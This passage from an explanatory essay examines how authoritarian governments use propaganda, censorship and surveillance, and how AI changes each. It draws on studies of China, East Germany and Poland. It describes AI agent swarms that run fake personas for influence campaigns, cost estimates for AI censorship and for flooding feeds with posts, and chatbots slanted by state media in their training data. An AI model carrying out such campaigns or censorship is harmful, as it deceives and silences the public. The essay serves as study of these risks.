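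Competition between officials could then push praise well beyond what appeals to the public. If every other governor calls the leader a genius, one who writes "capable" looks disloyal. This may be one reason governments keep producing propaganda that backfires. Huang's simpler explanation is that junior bureaucrats are used to the old methods and find crude propaganda easier to make. The explanations are hard to tell apart, since a parade can both impress the leader and intimidate the public. Compulsory praise also makes it hard for the leader to know what officials really think.

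### When praise costs almost nothing

Propaganda can still signal a government's strength after AI makes it cheaper. In the invented example, if AI cut both governments' costs to a hundredth, the strong one could still stand out by producing 3,000 units instead of 30. The signal fails if AI makes propaganda cost both governments the same, because the weak one can then match any volume the strong one can afford. It also fails if standing out takes more propaganda than people can notice, since few readers could tell 3,000 flattering posts from 10,000.

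Small language models running on ordinary computers can already write short political messages in the voices of different people. Large numbers of social media posts praising a government are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be that it commands thousands of obedient staff.

Other displays still require control over people and places. A weak government cannot easily fill a stadium, make every school teach the same weekly lesson or put one bulletin on every channel. A chatbot could have invented more impressive dreams than the Syrian soldiers did, but the officer showed power by making them recite their own. Rulers who want to look strong may therefore rely more on compulsory participation.

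AI could weaken some of these rituals too. A student can get a chatbot to write an essay on the leader's thought, and an official can get one to write a tribute, so written work may no longer show who is keen and who is indifferent. A superior who wants proof of loyalty would have to demand something harder to delegate, such as attending in person, publicly denouncing a colleague or enforcing an unpopular order. These would be a greater burden on officials than writing a poem, and the last two would also hurt other people.

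A government might also use AI to send new kinds of signal. For example, it could send people official text messages that mentioned what they had said in a private chat the day before. Each message would cost almost nothing to write, but only a government that could read private chats could send it. Such messages might frighten people more than any number of slogans.

### Synthetic crowds

AI may have a larger effect on what people think others believe. Governments have long used paid commenters and automated accounts to create the appearance of support, but the automated accounts were often recognizable because they posted the same text at regular intervals. Language models can vary what each account writes and let it hold conversations. *IO Factory* (2026) describes how groups of AI agents, which researchers call AI swarms, could keep up ordinary-looking identities for long periods while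 working towards a shared campaign goal.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of AI influence campaign. At the first, people use AI to write or translate messages, and at the second, they direct a set of fictitious people with distinct identities. At the third, AI agents change their messages or targets according to how people respond, with less human supervision. At the fourth, which Schroeder and colleagues consider speculative, the agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. A large volume of AI-written posts is not a swarm unless the agents producing them coordinate, adapt and persist.

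As of October 2026, Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. States do use AI in simpler ways. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2024 report on a pro-government network in Rwanda that used AI to post on X, and a 2025 study of a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, with no detectable loss of credibility. They expect operations that combine AI and human work to come before autonomous ones. AI would draft and vary the messages, while people would supply local knowledge, judgement and accounts that others already trust.

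The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would struggle to find any. Platforms restrict access to their data, and the signs of a campaign may become clear only after it has ended. *IO Factory* avoids these problems by simulating a whole campaign, which lets researchers trace each step. But the audience is also simulated, so the results cannot show how real people would respond.

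Suppose 100 people comment online about a rise in the price of bread, and 60 of them blame the government. If a propagandist adds 200 fake commenters who defend the government, the critics' share falls from 60% to 20%. Readers still know what bread costs, so the fake comments may not change their opinion of the government. But they have no similar way to check what strangers think, so some may wrongly conclude that hardly anyone shares their anger.

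People may learn to ignore online opinion once they know how easy it is to fake. Comments from genuine critics would then no longer convince the government's opponents that others agree with them. A government that wants its opponents to feel alone could therefore gain from fake comments whether or not people believe they are real.

A government's opponents can also fabricate crowds, and might make the government look weaker than it is. Schroeder and colleagues expect both governments and their challengers to use these tools in African countries affected by conflict. But a government can also interfere with the platform. When Facebook suspended accounts linked to Uganda's government during the 2021 election, the government blocked Facebook.

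Synthetic crowds directly reach only people who are online. In 2025 that was an estimated 36% of the population in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was still the most widely used source of news in the 38 African countries that the polling network Afrobarometer surveyed. But many journalists, politicians and civil servants are online. If a radio presenter repeats what seems online to be public opinion, listeners hear it without the clues that might have exposed the accounts behind it as fake.

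Another obstacle is that models perform worse in many African languages than in English, so a fictitious villager may make mistakes that real villagers notice. But automated detection also works less well in those languages, and a campaign can hire local people to correct the mistakes.

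## Censorship and distraction, by hand and by AI

Besides inventing comments, a government can delete real ones. Censorship can affect even people who discount claims from sources they distrust, because they can't weigh a report they have never seen. In China, the best-studied case, censorship seems to depend more on making information tiresome to find than on hiding it completely. This is often enough because most people aren't looking for it.

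### Fear, friction and flooding

In *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), the political scientist Margaret Roberts distinguishes three methods of censorship. Fear means threatening to punish people who spread or read forbidden information. Friction means making the information take more time or money to reach, for example by slowing down a website or removing it from search results. Flooding means publishing so much other material that people are distracted or can't find what matters.

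Fear works only if people know about the ban, but then they also know that the government has something to hide. In an interview with Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts said that friction and flooding steer internet users elsewhere without making the censorship obvious. Stanford REAP's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes friction as a tax on information. Anyone determined enough can get around it, but most people don't bother.

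China's Great Firewall blocks foreign websites, which in the mid-2010s included nine of the world's 20 most popular news sites. People could get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes traffic through another country. Some VPNs were free and others cost up to $25 a month, yet only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought one.

### Which posts the censors deleted

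King, Pan and Roberts (2013) studied what Chinese censors remove from social media in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. In the first half of 2011, their software downloaded posts from 1,382 websites before the censors reached them, then repeatedly checked which had disappeared. The posts covered 85 topics, from a video game to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei. Censors deleted about 13% of all posts, usually within a day. Deletion rates varied only moderately with the sensitivity of the topic, from 16% of posts on the least sensitive topics to 24% on the most sensitive.

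Censors mainly targeted posts about events that might bring people together. King and colleagues identified 87 surges in posting and traced each to an event. When the event involved protests, or people with a record of organising them, the share of posts deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher during the surge than at other times. During surges about government policy, it was one point lower. Posts that attacked the government, even viciously, were no more likely to be deleted than others.

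Censors also deleted posts that had nothing to do with the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a false rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation set off a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province, and censors removed much of the discussion. On a local website, they deleted every post supporting an environmental campaigner whom the central government also supported, probably because the campaigner had organised people before.

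This makes sense if protest depends on thresholds, as in Granovetter's model. People who read a complaint about a corrupt mayor may learn little about what others will do, but people who read about a crowd outside the mayor's office learn that some have already started protesting. Deleting the news can stop others from joining without changing anyone's opinion of the mayor. Leaving the complaint up may even help the central government identify bad officials.

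King and colleagues could not observe posts that people were too afraid to write or that automatic filters blocked before publication. Their data also predate Xi Jinping's rule, and the censors' priorities may have changed since. Other researchers disagree about the censors' motive. *Dilemma of Criticism* cites a 2014 study in which Tai argues that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The two explanations are hard to separate when news of a protest also makes the government look bad.

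### Changing the subject

The Chinese government also writes social media posts that appear to come from ordinary people. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, estimate that it produces about 448 million a year. The writers, known as the "50 cent party", mostly avoided arguments, changed the subject, and praised China and the Party's revolutionary history, although many observers had assumed that they argued with the government's critics. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Behind China's viral curtain*, the posts were meant to look like viral outbursts and to distract people from actual or potential protests.

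Arguing with a critic draws attention to the complaint and requires a convincing reply, while a distraction only has to be noticed. The study is good evidence of what the government was trying to do, but it did not measure whether readers were distracted.

### Free access to the uncensored internet

If friction keeps people from forbidden information, removing the friction should lead them to read more of that information. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with students at two universities in Beijing. They surveyed 1,807 students in November 2015 and set aside 331 who already used tools to bypass censorship. They then gave 963 of the others, chosen at random, 18 months of free access to a fast, reliable VPN.

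Of the students who received only the VPN, 53% activated it, compared with 86% of students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service. Fewer than 5% of the students who actively used the VPN regularly visited foreign news sites. Active users spent more of their time on Google, YouTube and social media.

Chen and Yang encouraged 650 of the students with VPNs to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters about blocked websites, which had little effect. For the next two months they offered $2.50 for each correct answer to four quizzes, whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. This worked, and the students kept reading after the payments stopped. Those who had activated the VPN spent 4.4 more minutes a week on the newspaper than students who had received no encouragement. When the free VPN subscription ended, about 23% of the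 encouraged students paid to renew it.

By April 2017 the encouraged students knew more about censored events than other students did. They answered about 0.9 more questions correctly on a seven-question quiz about recent sensitive news, and were 42% more likely to have heard of protests in Hong Kong and elsewhere in Greater China. They knew no more about news that the Chinese media had covered. Almost nobody in any group claimed to have heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", which Chen and Yang had made up.

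Their opinions changed too. They trusted the central government less than other students did, by 1.6 points on a scale of 0 to 10, and expected the economy to grow by 5.9% that year, compared with 6.8% among other students. About 35% planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, up from 21%. But they were no more likely to report taking part in protests. These averages include students who never read the newspaper, so the effect on those who did was probably about twice as large.

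Chen and Yang put the typical persuasion rate at about 45%, far above the rate for Hitler's first radio campaign. The two rates are not really comparable, because many of the students' answers were on scales, and a student counted as persuaded if their answer crossed the midpoint of everyone's answers. The students' beliefs also did not always become more accurate. Their forecast for the Chinese stock market was slightly worse than other students'.

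Fear does not seem to have kept the students from foreign news. A few dollars would hardly have overcome a serious fear of punishment, and about 69% of the students did not completely trust the central government, whether measured by a direct question or by a list experiment, which hides individual answers. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated how much they would learn. Nearly all knew censorship existed, but they had little experience of what it kept from them. Censorship had therefore reduced the demand for information as well as the supply.

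The information did not spread far. When a student who read foreign news knew about a censored event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang used these results to simulate the whole student population, and found that giving many more students a VPN would leave most of them uninformed about a typical censored event, but giving all of them both the VPN and the encouragement would inform nearly everyone. The students were unusually well-educated young people. Others might be less curious, or might learn more because they know less to begin with.

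### When censorship backfired

People do make an effort to evade censorship when it takes away something they already use. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) tracked posts tagged with locations in mainland China and found that the number of daily users fell by nearly half. The other 53% kept using Instagram, which required a VPN. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China.

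Most of the people who turned to VPNs when China blocked Instagram in 2014 wanted to keep up with friends and celebrities, but a VPN opens every blocked site at once. Hobbs and Roberts call the result a gateway effect. New Twitter accounts in mainland China increased more than sixfold on the day of the block. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, rose over the next few days. The new Twitter users followed mainly entertainers and athletes, but within days they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users.

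The Chinese government later made VPNs harder to get. In an article on the research, the Open Technology Fund notes that Apple removed them from its Chinese app store in 2017, and that Vietnam found it futile to block Facebook because so many people had learned to get round the block.

Censorship can also backfire when people can see what is missing. *Sometimes Less Is More* (Gläßel and Paula, 2019) compares 17,551 ratings of East German state media from weekly surveys with daily West German television news. In 1989, the state news concealed and distorted the mass emigration of East Germans. Viewers who could receive West German television strongly disapproved of this coverage.

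This seems to conflict with Kern and Hainmueller's finding that Western television made young East Germans more content. But both could be true, since a viewer can enjoy Western entertainment for years and still be angry when the state news denies a crisis that Western television is showing. The ratings measure opinions of news programmes, so they don't show that this anger led people to protest.

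*Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020) argues that people resist censorship when they are aware of it, have a reason to seek the censored information and have the means to get it. The Beijing students had the means but saw little reason to use them, while Instagram's users met all three conditions.

### Filters that can judge meaning

In 2013, King and colleagues wrote that no known automated method came close to the accuracy of China's human censors. A single website could employ up to 1,000 of them. Automatic filters mostly matched keywords, and people easily evaded them. When filters blocked the word for "harmonious", part of an official slogan that critics mocked, people wrote "river crab", which sounds similar in Chinese.

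Keyword searches also return harmless posts. When migrant workers rioted in the city of Zengcheng in 2011, a search for the city's name would have found posts about both the riots and the lychee harvest, so people had to read them all. A language model can usually tell the two apart, and can often work out from the rest of a sentence that "river crab" doesn't refer to the animal. Models that process images can classify a photograph of a crowd or a screenshot of a banned article in the same way.

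Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day. If a person needs 20 seconds to judge each one, the platform needs about 7,000 people working eight-hour shifts. If a small model does the work instead, processing 300 tokens (words or parts of words) per post, including its instructions, at $0.10 per million tokens, checking every post costs $300 a day. The model can also check each post before anyone else sees it, whereas human censors often took hours, during which a crowd could gather.

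A model that wrongly deleted one harmless post in a hundred would still annoy up to 100,000 people a day and make them aware of the censorship. A government could avoid this by leaving doubtful posts up and showing them to fewer people. AI would then add friction that the writers might mistake for a lack of interest in their posts. If the government also used AI to identify the writers and punish them, it would add fear.

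Flooding becomes cheaper too. At 100 tokens per post and $0.40 per million tokens, generating 448 million posts would cost about $18,000. The posts wouldn't need to be persuasive. Software could release them as soon as it detected a surge of interest in a protest.

### Chatbots that refuse or slant their answers

A chatbot can censor by refusing to answer or by leaving things out. A refusal is like a blocked website, because the user knows that something is missing and may look elsewhere, whereas a smooth but incomplete answer gives no sign that anything was left out.

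*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the model's answers closely matched the Chinese government's political preferences. DeepSeek is subject to Chinese regulation, and the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman writes in *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) that one might expect such a model to favour the government because its makers had orders to ensure that it did.

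Chatbots could also weaken censorship. The Beijing students rarely visited foreign news sites until someone gave them a reason to. An uncensored assistant, unlike a state-approved one, could tell them about a suppressed scandal when they asked an ordinary question about a company, even if they didn't know that a blocked newspaper had reported it.

### State media in the training data

A government can influence a chatbot without controlling the company that makes it. Language models learn from web text, and Waight and colleagues found that Chinese state media make up a noticeable part of that text. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages that matched any of about 730,000 articles that the government had scripted or had distributed through an app for studying Xi Jinping's ideas.

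About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, which was 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still have most of the copied text.

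Companies keep the training data of commercial models secret. Waight and colleagues therefore gave several models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, which suggests that those phrases were in their training data.

The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2, a model that anyone can download and modify. After training on only 6,400 government-scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news and general Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. Training on 64,000 scripted articles changed the model's description of China from an autocracy to a democratic country.

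Commercial models show a pattern that fits this explanation. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers into one language. Nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time. With an AI model as the judge, the figure for questions about China was 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Across 37 countries with languages spoken mostly within their borders, models also tended to describe a government more favourably in its own language where the press was less free.

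These comparisons have weaknesses. Chinese-language writing might be kinder to China than English writing even without state control, and the comparison between countries shows only a correlation. The judges chose the more favourable of two answers, which does not show how far apart the answers were or whether either was false. The Llama experiment is the best evidence of cause and effect, but commercial training may work differently. The original tests used models that are now old, although Waight and colleagues report similar results for the phrase, language and country tests with the newest models available at publication.

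If the effect is real, even an American chatbot can pass on state media's claims to people who would distrust the original source. Waight and colleagues think this influence has been unintentional so far, but a government that knows about it could publish text specifically for models to learn from. State media are well placed to do this because they are usually free to read, while many independent publishers charge for access. Censorship also helps by removing critical text that might have balanced the training data.

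### What still limits censorship

People can invent new slang faster than developers can retrain a model. If friends agree in person to call a march "the picnic", their messages may contain nothing that reveals the march. The code becomes easier to detect as more people use it, because some will mention banners or police in the same conversation. A protest needs many participants, so a code obscure enough to evade the censor may reach too few people. Once the censor works out the code, deleting every mention of picnics would alert people planning real ones to the censorship.

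Sudden blocks may become riskier as people come to depend on AI. A government that abruptly banned a foreign chatbot could drive its users to VPNs, as the Instagram block did, especially if they needed it for work. Blocking it before it became popular, or offering an equally good domestic one, would cause much less trouble.

Open-weight models are harder to control, because people can download them and run them on their own computers. A government can't change a copy after someone has downloaded it, and skilled users can retrain one to stop it refusing questions. But the model keeps any slant from its training data unless someone corrects it, and without an internet connection it can't provide news of a protest that began this morning. Also, most people may not bother to install one, just as most of the Beijing students ignored foreign news.

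Closing a country off completely would harm its economy. Chen and Yang note that the Chinese government could have disrupted VPNs far more thoroughly than it did during their study, and suggest that it held back because many businesses relied on them. AI may reduce this harm, because a domestic assistant could give engineers and traders translated foreign research without the politics. But they would still need to reach foreign customers, colleagues and software, and other people can read the news through any connection the government leaves open for that purpose.

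## What informers and secret police achieved

A censor can delete a call to protest without knowing anything about its author, but secret police try to find out who the author is, who their friends are and what they are planning. For most of the twentieth century this work depended on officers and informers. East Germany had one of the densest informer networks in history, and enough of its files survived for researchers to study the network's effects. There is good evidence that it did lasting harm to East German society. The evidence that communist secret police prevented protest is weaker, and some of their methods may have provoked it.

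### The Stasi's staff and informers

By the end of the 1980s the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to the BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's files after German reunification. They watched a country of about 16 million people. *A State of Secrecy* (University of Nebraska Press, 2021) notes that the Stasi was far larger than Hitler's Gestapo.

Not all of these people spied on their neighbours. Some employees were bodyguards or passport inspectors, and some informers only provided logistical help. Figures in *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment* (Steinert, 2023) imply that about 62% of informers mainly watched possible dissidents. Estimates of the total also vary. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) puts it at 142,000 in the 1980s, or 0.84% of the population. Some 620,000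 people worked undercover for the Stasi over the life of the state, according to research reported in DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008).

Stasi officers chose whom to approach and generally turned volunteers away. Lichter and colleagues recount that some people agreed out of conviction and others for personal advantages, such as help with their careers. Officers very rarely forced anyone. Informers kept their ordinary jobs and friends, because those were their sources, and regularly met an officer in secret. The Stasi found it more practical to watch the opposition by recruiting people already in it than by sending in outsiders, according to Barbara Miller's *The Stasi Files Unveiled*. Many informers therefore worked alongside the groups they reported on.

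### From suspicion to punishment

If an informer reported that a colleague had been criticising the government, officers could open an "operative identity check" to find out whether the suspicion was justified. They might question other informers, read the colleague's letters, tap the telephone or secretly search the flat. If they found evidence of hostility, they moved the case to a more serious category, the "operational procedure", which could end in prison, preventive measures or the suspect's recruitment as an informer.

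East Germany imprisoned between 200,000 and 250,000 people for political reasons from 1949 to 1989. The authorities could also impose many punishments without going to court, such as refusing a suspect a university place or a promotion, and they often made trouble for the suspect's family.

The Stasi called its most secretive method "decomposition". Officers sent anonymous love letters to break up marriages, had informers spread rumours within opposition groups, and steered people towards alcohol or gambling. They broke into flats and removed objects to make the occupants feel they were losing control of their lives. Several victims killed themselves. Unlike an arrest, which friends and relatives could blame on the police, decomposition might look to its victim like nothing more than a failing marriage and a stalled career.

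### How spying can suppress opposition

The most direct way to prevent a protest is to remove its organisers. People differ in how many others must be protesting before they will join, so arresting the one person willing to start can prevent a protest that many would have joined.

Spying also frightens people who aren't being watched, because they can't be sure they aren't. Hager and Krakowski (2022), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, quote the Polish activist Eugeniusz Gatnar, who knew the secret police were following him. He kept reminding himself not to cross the street on a red light and to validate his tram ticket.

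Finally, spying makes it dangerous to trust people. If one person in a hundred were an informer and groups formed at random, a group of ten would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one informer, and a group of fifty about a 40% chance. The risk in an opposition group was much higher because the Stasi deliberately recruited members of such groups. Suspicion could also do damage where there was no informer. After the Polish secret police took an interest in the novelist Stanisław Lem, rumours spread that Lem was working for them, and a long-time mentor broke off contact with him.

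### What spying did to East German society

Lichter and colleagues tested whether this damage to trust was real and how long it lasted. Each Stasi district office decided how to watch its own territory, and some recruited many more informers than others. The districts had no power to make laws, so in principle little else should have changed at a district border. The researchers used surveys from the two decades after 1990 to compare people who had lived in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of these borders just before the Berlin Wall fell.

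Informers who actively spied made up 0.38% of the population in the average county, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. In a county of 100,000 people, an increase of one standard deviation would mean 140 informers on top of the usual 380. Lichter and colleagues estimate that such an increase had these effects:

| Outcome after reunification | Effect of one standard deviation more informers |
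|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | 84 euros lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |

The loss of income was about as large as the loss expected from 0.6 fewer years of schooling. People from heavily watched counties also got less education, which accounts for much of the economic effect. They were already less interested in politics in the first years after reunification, while the effects on income and unemployment became clear only in the mid-1990s. This timing fits the view of Lichter and colleagues that the loss of trust and civic engagement later harmed people economically. The effects were smaller for people born in 1974 or later, who had spent only part of their childhood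 under the regime.

The finding on trust depends heavily on comparing paired counties across district borders. Across East Germany as a whole, people from counties with more informers were slightly more trusting than others. Lichter and colleagues suspect that the Stasi sent more informers to places that already had more trust and better economic prospects. They found no significant differences between the paired counties in the characteristics they could measure, including religion, voting and unemployment before the war. But the comparison covers only 14 districts, and those with zealous Stasi leaders may have differed in ways for which there are no statistics.

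These results measure lasting social damage, not how well the Stasi prevented revolt. People who distrust one another may find it harder to organise, but the study didn't test whether heavily watched counties had fewer protests. And because it compared counties with one another, it couldn't show whether fear of informers had kept people quiet if that effect was equally strong in every county.

### Spying and protest in Poland

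Hager and Krakowski examined protest directly, and their results initially suggested that surveillance increased it. They counted 276 strikes by the independent trade union Solidarity between 1980 and 1986 in Upper Silesia, an industrial region of communist Poland. Each additional secret police officer in a municipality was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest, or 0.16 when they compared the same municipality in different years.

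An additional officer was also associated with 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage. Hager and Krakowski measured sabotage using records of "voluntary" Saturday work, which was compulsory in practice. Many people signed the attendance list and then did nothing, so the researchers treated a low value of work per person as a sign of resistance.

The police may have sent more officers to places where they expected trouble. To account for this, Hager and Krakowski used an instrumental variable, something that affects the number of officers but should have no other connection with protest. In the early years of communist rule, the secret police had pressed some Catholic priests into spying, and these priests helped recruit more informers, sometimes by passing on what they heard in confession. The Church decided where priests served, so whether a town got a priest the police could compromise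 should have been largely a matter of chance. Estimates based on these priests also showed more protest and less sabotage where there were more officers.

The protest result did not hold up. In a correction to *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2024) explained that they had included their control variables in only one of the calculation's two stages. Including them in both reduced the protest estimate from 0.154 to 0.038, which was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error includes both a small decrease in protest and an increase larger than the original 0.09. The estimated reduction in sabotage grew to 0.171 standard deviations.

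The protest finding now rests mainly on the correlation, which may reflect where officers were placed. Hager and Krakowski also collected 62 testimonies from dissidents, in which anger was the emotion most closely associated with surveillance. This shows that spying angered some people into resisting. But people who gave up out of fear were less likely to leave testimony as dissidents, so these accounts can't show whether resisting or giving up was more common.

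The testimonies also describe how informers could indirectly encourage protest. When anyone might be a spy, people had a reason to prove that they were not. A Catholic group in Katowice, secretly a centre of opposition, suspected a newcomer, Kazimierz Świtoń, of working for the police and accepted him only after he had joined a public hunger strike.

Hager and Krakowski suggest that sabotage fell because protest leaders kept their followers disciplined, so as not to give the government an excuse for violence. But the sabotage figures cover 1975 to 1979, before Solidarity was founded in 1980. Fear is a simpler explanation. Workers who shirk alone gain little and have no crowd to hide in, so even a modest risk of discovery might deter them.

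### Informers and arrests

One might expect a government with more informers to arrest more people. Steinert argues that the opposite can happen, depending on which mistakes the government most wants to avoid. A false positive is a harmless person whom the police treat as a threat, and a false negative is a real opponent whom they miss. Two ratios describe how well the police choose their targets:

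precision = real opponents punished / everyone punished

recall = real opponents punished / all real opponents

Suppose a town has 20 real opponents of the government and 80 harmless people who look equally suspicious. A government determined to miss nobody arrests all 100, though only 20% of them are opponents. If informers can clear 60 of the harmless people, the government arrests the remaining 40, including all 20 opponents. A more cautious government, which arrests only people it is sure about, might arrest five people with poor information and 15 with good information. Better surveillance therefore reduces arrests in the first case and increases them in the second.

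Steinert considers East Germany an example of the first kind of government. In county records from the 1980s, having more informers in one year was associated with fewer political imprisonments the next. The average difference between low and high levels of spying was about five imprisonments. More informers were also associated with more decomposition. Steinert's explanation is that the Stasi needed informers close to its targets to carry out decomposition, and had less need to imprison people as a warning when everyone already expected to be caught.

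The link with decomposition disappeared in some of Steinert's statistical checks. The link with imprisonment remained, but Lichter and colleagues, who also had prisoner data for 1984 to 1988, found a slightly positive and rather unsystematic relationship between informers and political arrests. So the result may depend on which other differences between counties researchers adjust for.

Steinert's result, if right, could also mean that people dissented less where there were more informers, leaving the Stasi with fewer people to arrest. Steinert doubts that East Germans knew how closely the Stasi was watching their area, and quotes a former political prisoner who had not known which colleagues were informers. But people can sense that they are being watched without knowing by whom. Lichter and colleagues found that after reunification, people from districts with more informers were more likely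 to ask to see their Stasi files.

### Political prisoners and the protests of 1989

Imprisoning organisers stops them from organising protests, but it also gives their friends and relatives a grievance against the government. *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization* (Steinert and Dworschak, 2023) tested which effect was stronger by measuring how soon each of 69 East German counties joined the protests that began in Leipzig on 4 September 1989. Counties with 60 political prisoners between 1985 and 1988 joined about a week earlier than counties with nine. Each additional prisoner made a county about 2.5% more likely to begin protesting at any given moment. A week mattered because early protests showed people elsewhere that it was becoming safer to join.

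Counties with more opponents of the regime would probably have had both more prisoners and earlier protests. Steinert and Dworschak tried to account for this by adjusting for the number of people the Stasi had registered as dissidents. But that number did not help predict when a county would protest, so it may be a poor measure of hidden opposition. They got similar results when they used the protests of 1953 instead, which makes the finding more credible, though protests 36 years earlier are also an imperfect measure.

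Former prisoners said in interviews that arrests angered their colleagues and friends, and that visiting relatives spread news of bad treatment. Some released prisoners also joined the protests, but Steinert and Dworschak think the anger of people around them mattered more. If so, decomposition had an advantage for the Stasi because it could disable an opponent without making the government's responsibility obvious. But it could not frighten other people if they did not notice it.

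### The limits of human surveillance

Watching people this closely took an enormous staff. At the Stasi's ratio, a country of 100 million would need about 570,000 full-time employees and 1.2 million informers. The employees have to be paid, and in East Germany most of them could otherwise have done more productive work.

Informers were also unreliable. People who informed for the sake of their careers had a reason to supply reports even when they had nothing to report. An informer inside an opposition group had to do some of the group's work to stay trusted, and so helped a group that the Stasi wanted to destroy. The Stasi was also sometimes inconsistent about whom informers should see. Miller describes an informer, code-named "Stephana", whom officers repeatedly told to stop seeing a man who had applied to leave the country, although such contacts were what made informers useful.

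A network large enough to watch everyone is also hard to hide. Hager and Krakowski think that surveillance provokes resistance mainly when it is fairly visible, widespread and continuous, as it was in Poland. Opponents there found they could make informers less useful by giving up secrecy. A student association in Katowice posted its members' names on notice boards and made its demands in public. The secret police acknowledged in briefings that informers at the university had become less important and were submitting far fewer reports.

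The Stasi kept most of the information it did collect on paper. The Stasi Records Archive holds 111 kilometres of documents, even though officers destroyed many files in late 1989. If a metre of shelving holds about 10,000 sheets, that is roughly 1.1 billion sheets. One person reading a sheet a minute would need about 10,000 working years to read them all. Lichter and colleagues also mention two million bugged telephone conversations. If each conversation took an hour to transcribe and summarise, the work would have occupied about 1,200 people for a year.

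It is hard to know how much of this material went unread. If they had done nothing else, the Stasi's entire staff could have read every surviving sheet once in about five weeks. Making connections was harder, because an officer who wanted to know whether a suspect's new friend had appeared in another county's reports had to rely on index cards, and on somebody having thought the name worth recording. Much of the material was also trivial. Mozilla's blog post *If we knew that, comrades, we wouldn’t be doing all this* takes its title from a remark that Erich Mielke, who ran the Stasi for 32 years, made after asking his officers, "Who is who?" A large share of the population was already informing, so recruiting more people would have produced more reports without making it much easier to find the few that mattered. Software can now do much of the work of transcribing, sorting and matching names.

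## What AI surveillance has achieved and where it errs

It is hard to tell whether AI surveillance prevents protest, because governments buy surveillance systems mainly where they expect trouble. The best measurement so far is of facial recognition in China in the 2010s. Governments have since begun using language models to compile files on people, but no comparable study has measured how that affects protest.

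### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared police purchases of facial recognition with records of unrest across China. They searched about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 companies that make the technology, and found some 28,000 by police and other security agencies. One 2018 contract from Heilongjiang province required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

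Their records of unrest came from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. It listed 9,267 relevant events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a policy change, and threats, such as threats to boycott.

Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Places with a lot of police AI would therefore tend to have a history of unrest even if the AI worked, so comparing them directly with other places would be misleading.

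Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get round this problem, because it affects whether people gather and the police can't control it. They used a statistical procedure to select the combinations of 18 daily measurements, such as rainfall, thunder and visibility, that best predicted unrest in one place when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then tested whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it where police had already bought more AI.

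It did. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the same weather raised it by only 0.69, which is a quarter less. The results tables give these figures for AI and for the other things that Beraja and colleagues tested:

| One standard deviation more of | Change in the weather's effect on unrest |
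|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 25% smaller |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | 62% smaller |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies | 5% smaller, possibly by chance |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 1% smaller, possibly by chance |

The third row is a placebo test. Hospitals, schools and public banks also buy facial recognition. If prefectures that readily adopted new technology were simply better governed and calmer, AI in hospitals would also have appeared to reduce unrest, but it had no clear effect. Cameras without facial recognition didn't reduce unrest either, so people probably weren't staying home just because they saw a camera.

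The purchases also changed police work. The average prefecture hired about 59 officers a year, but hiring was significantly lower a year after a police department bought facial recognition, and more of the recruits were hired for desk jobs rather than patrols. The software seems to have replaced some officers on the street while creating work for people who could analyse its output.

### How firm the Chinese result is

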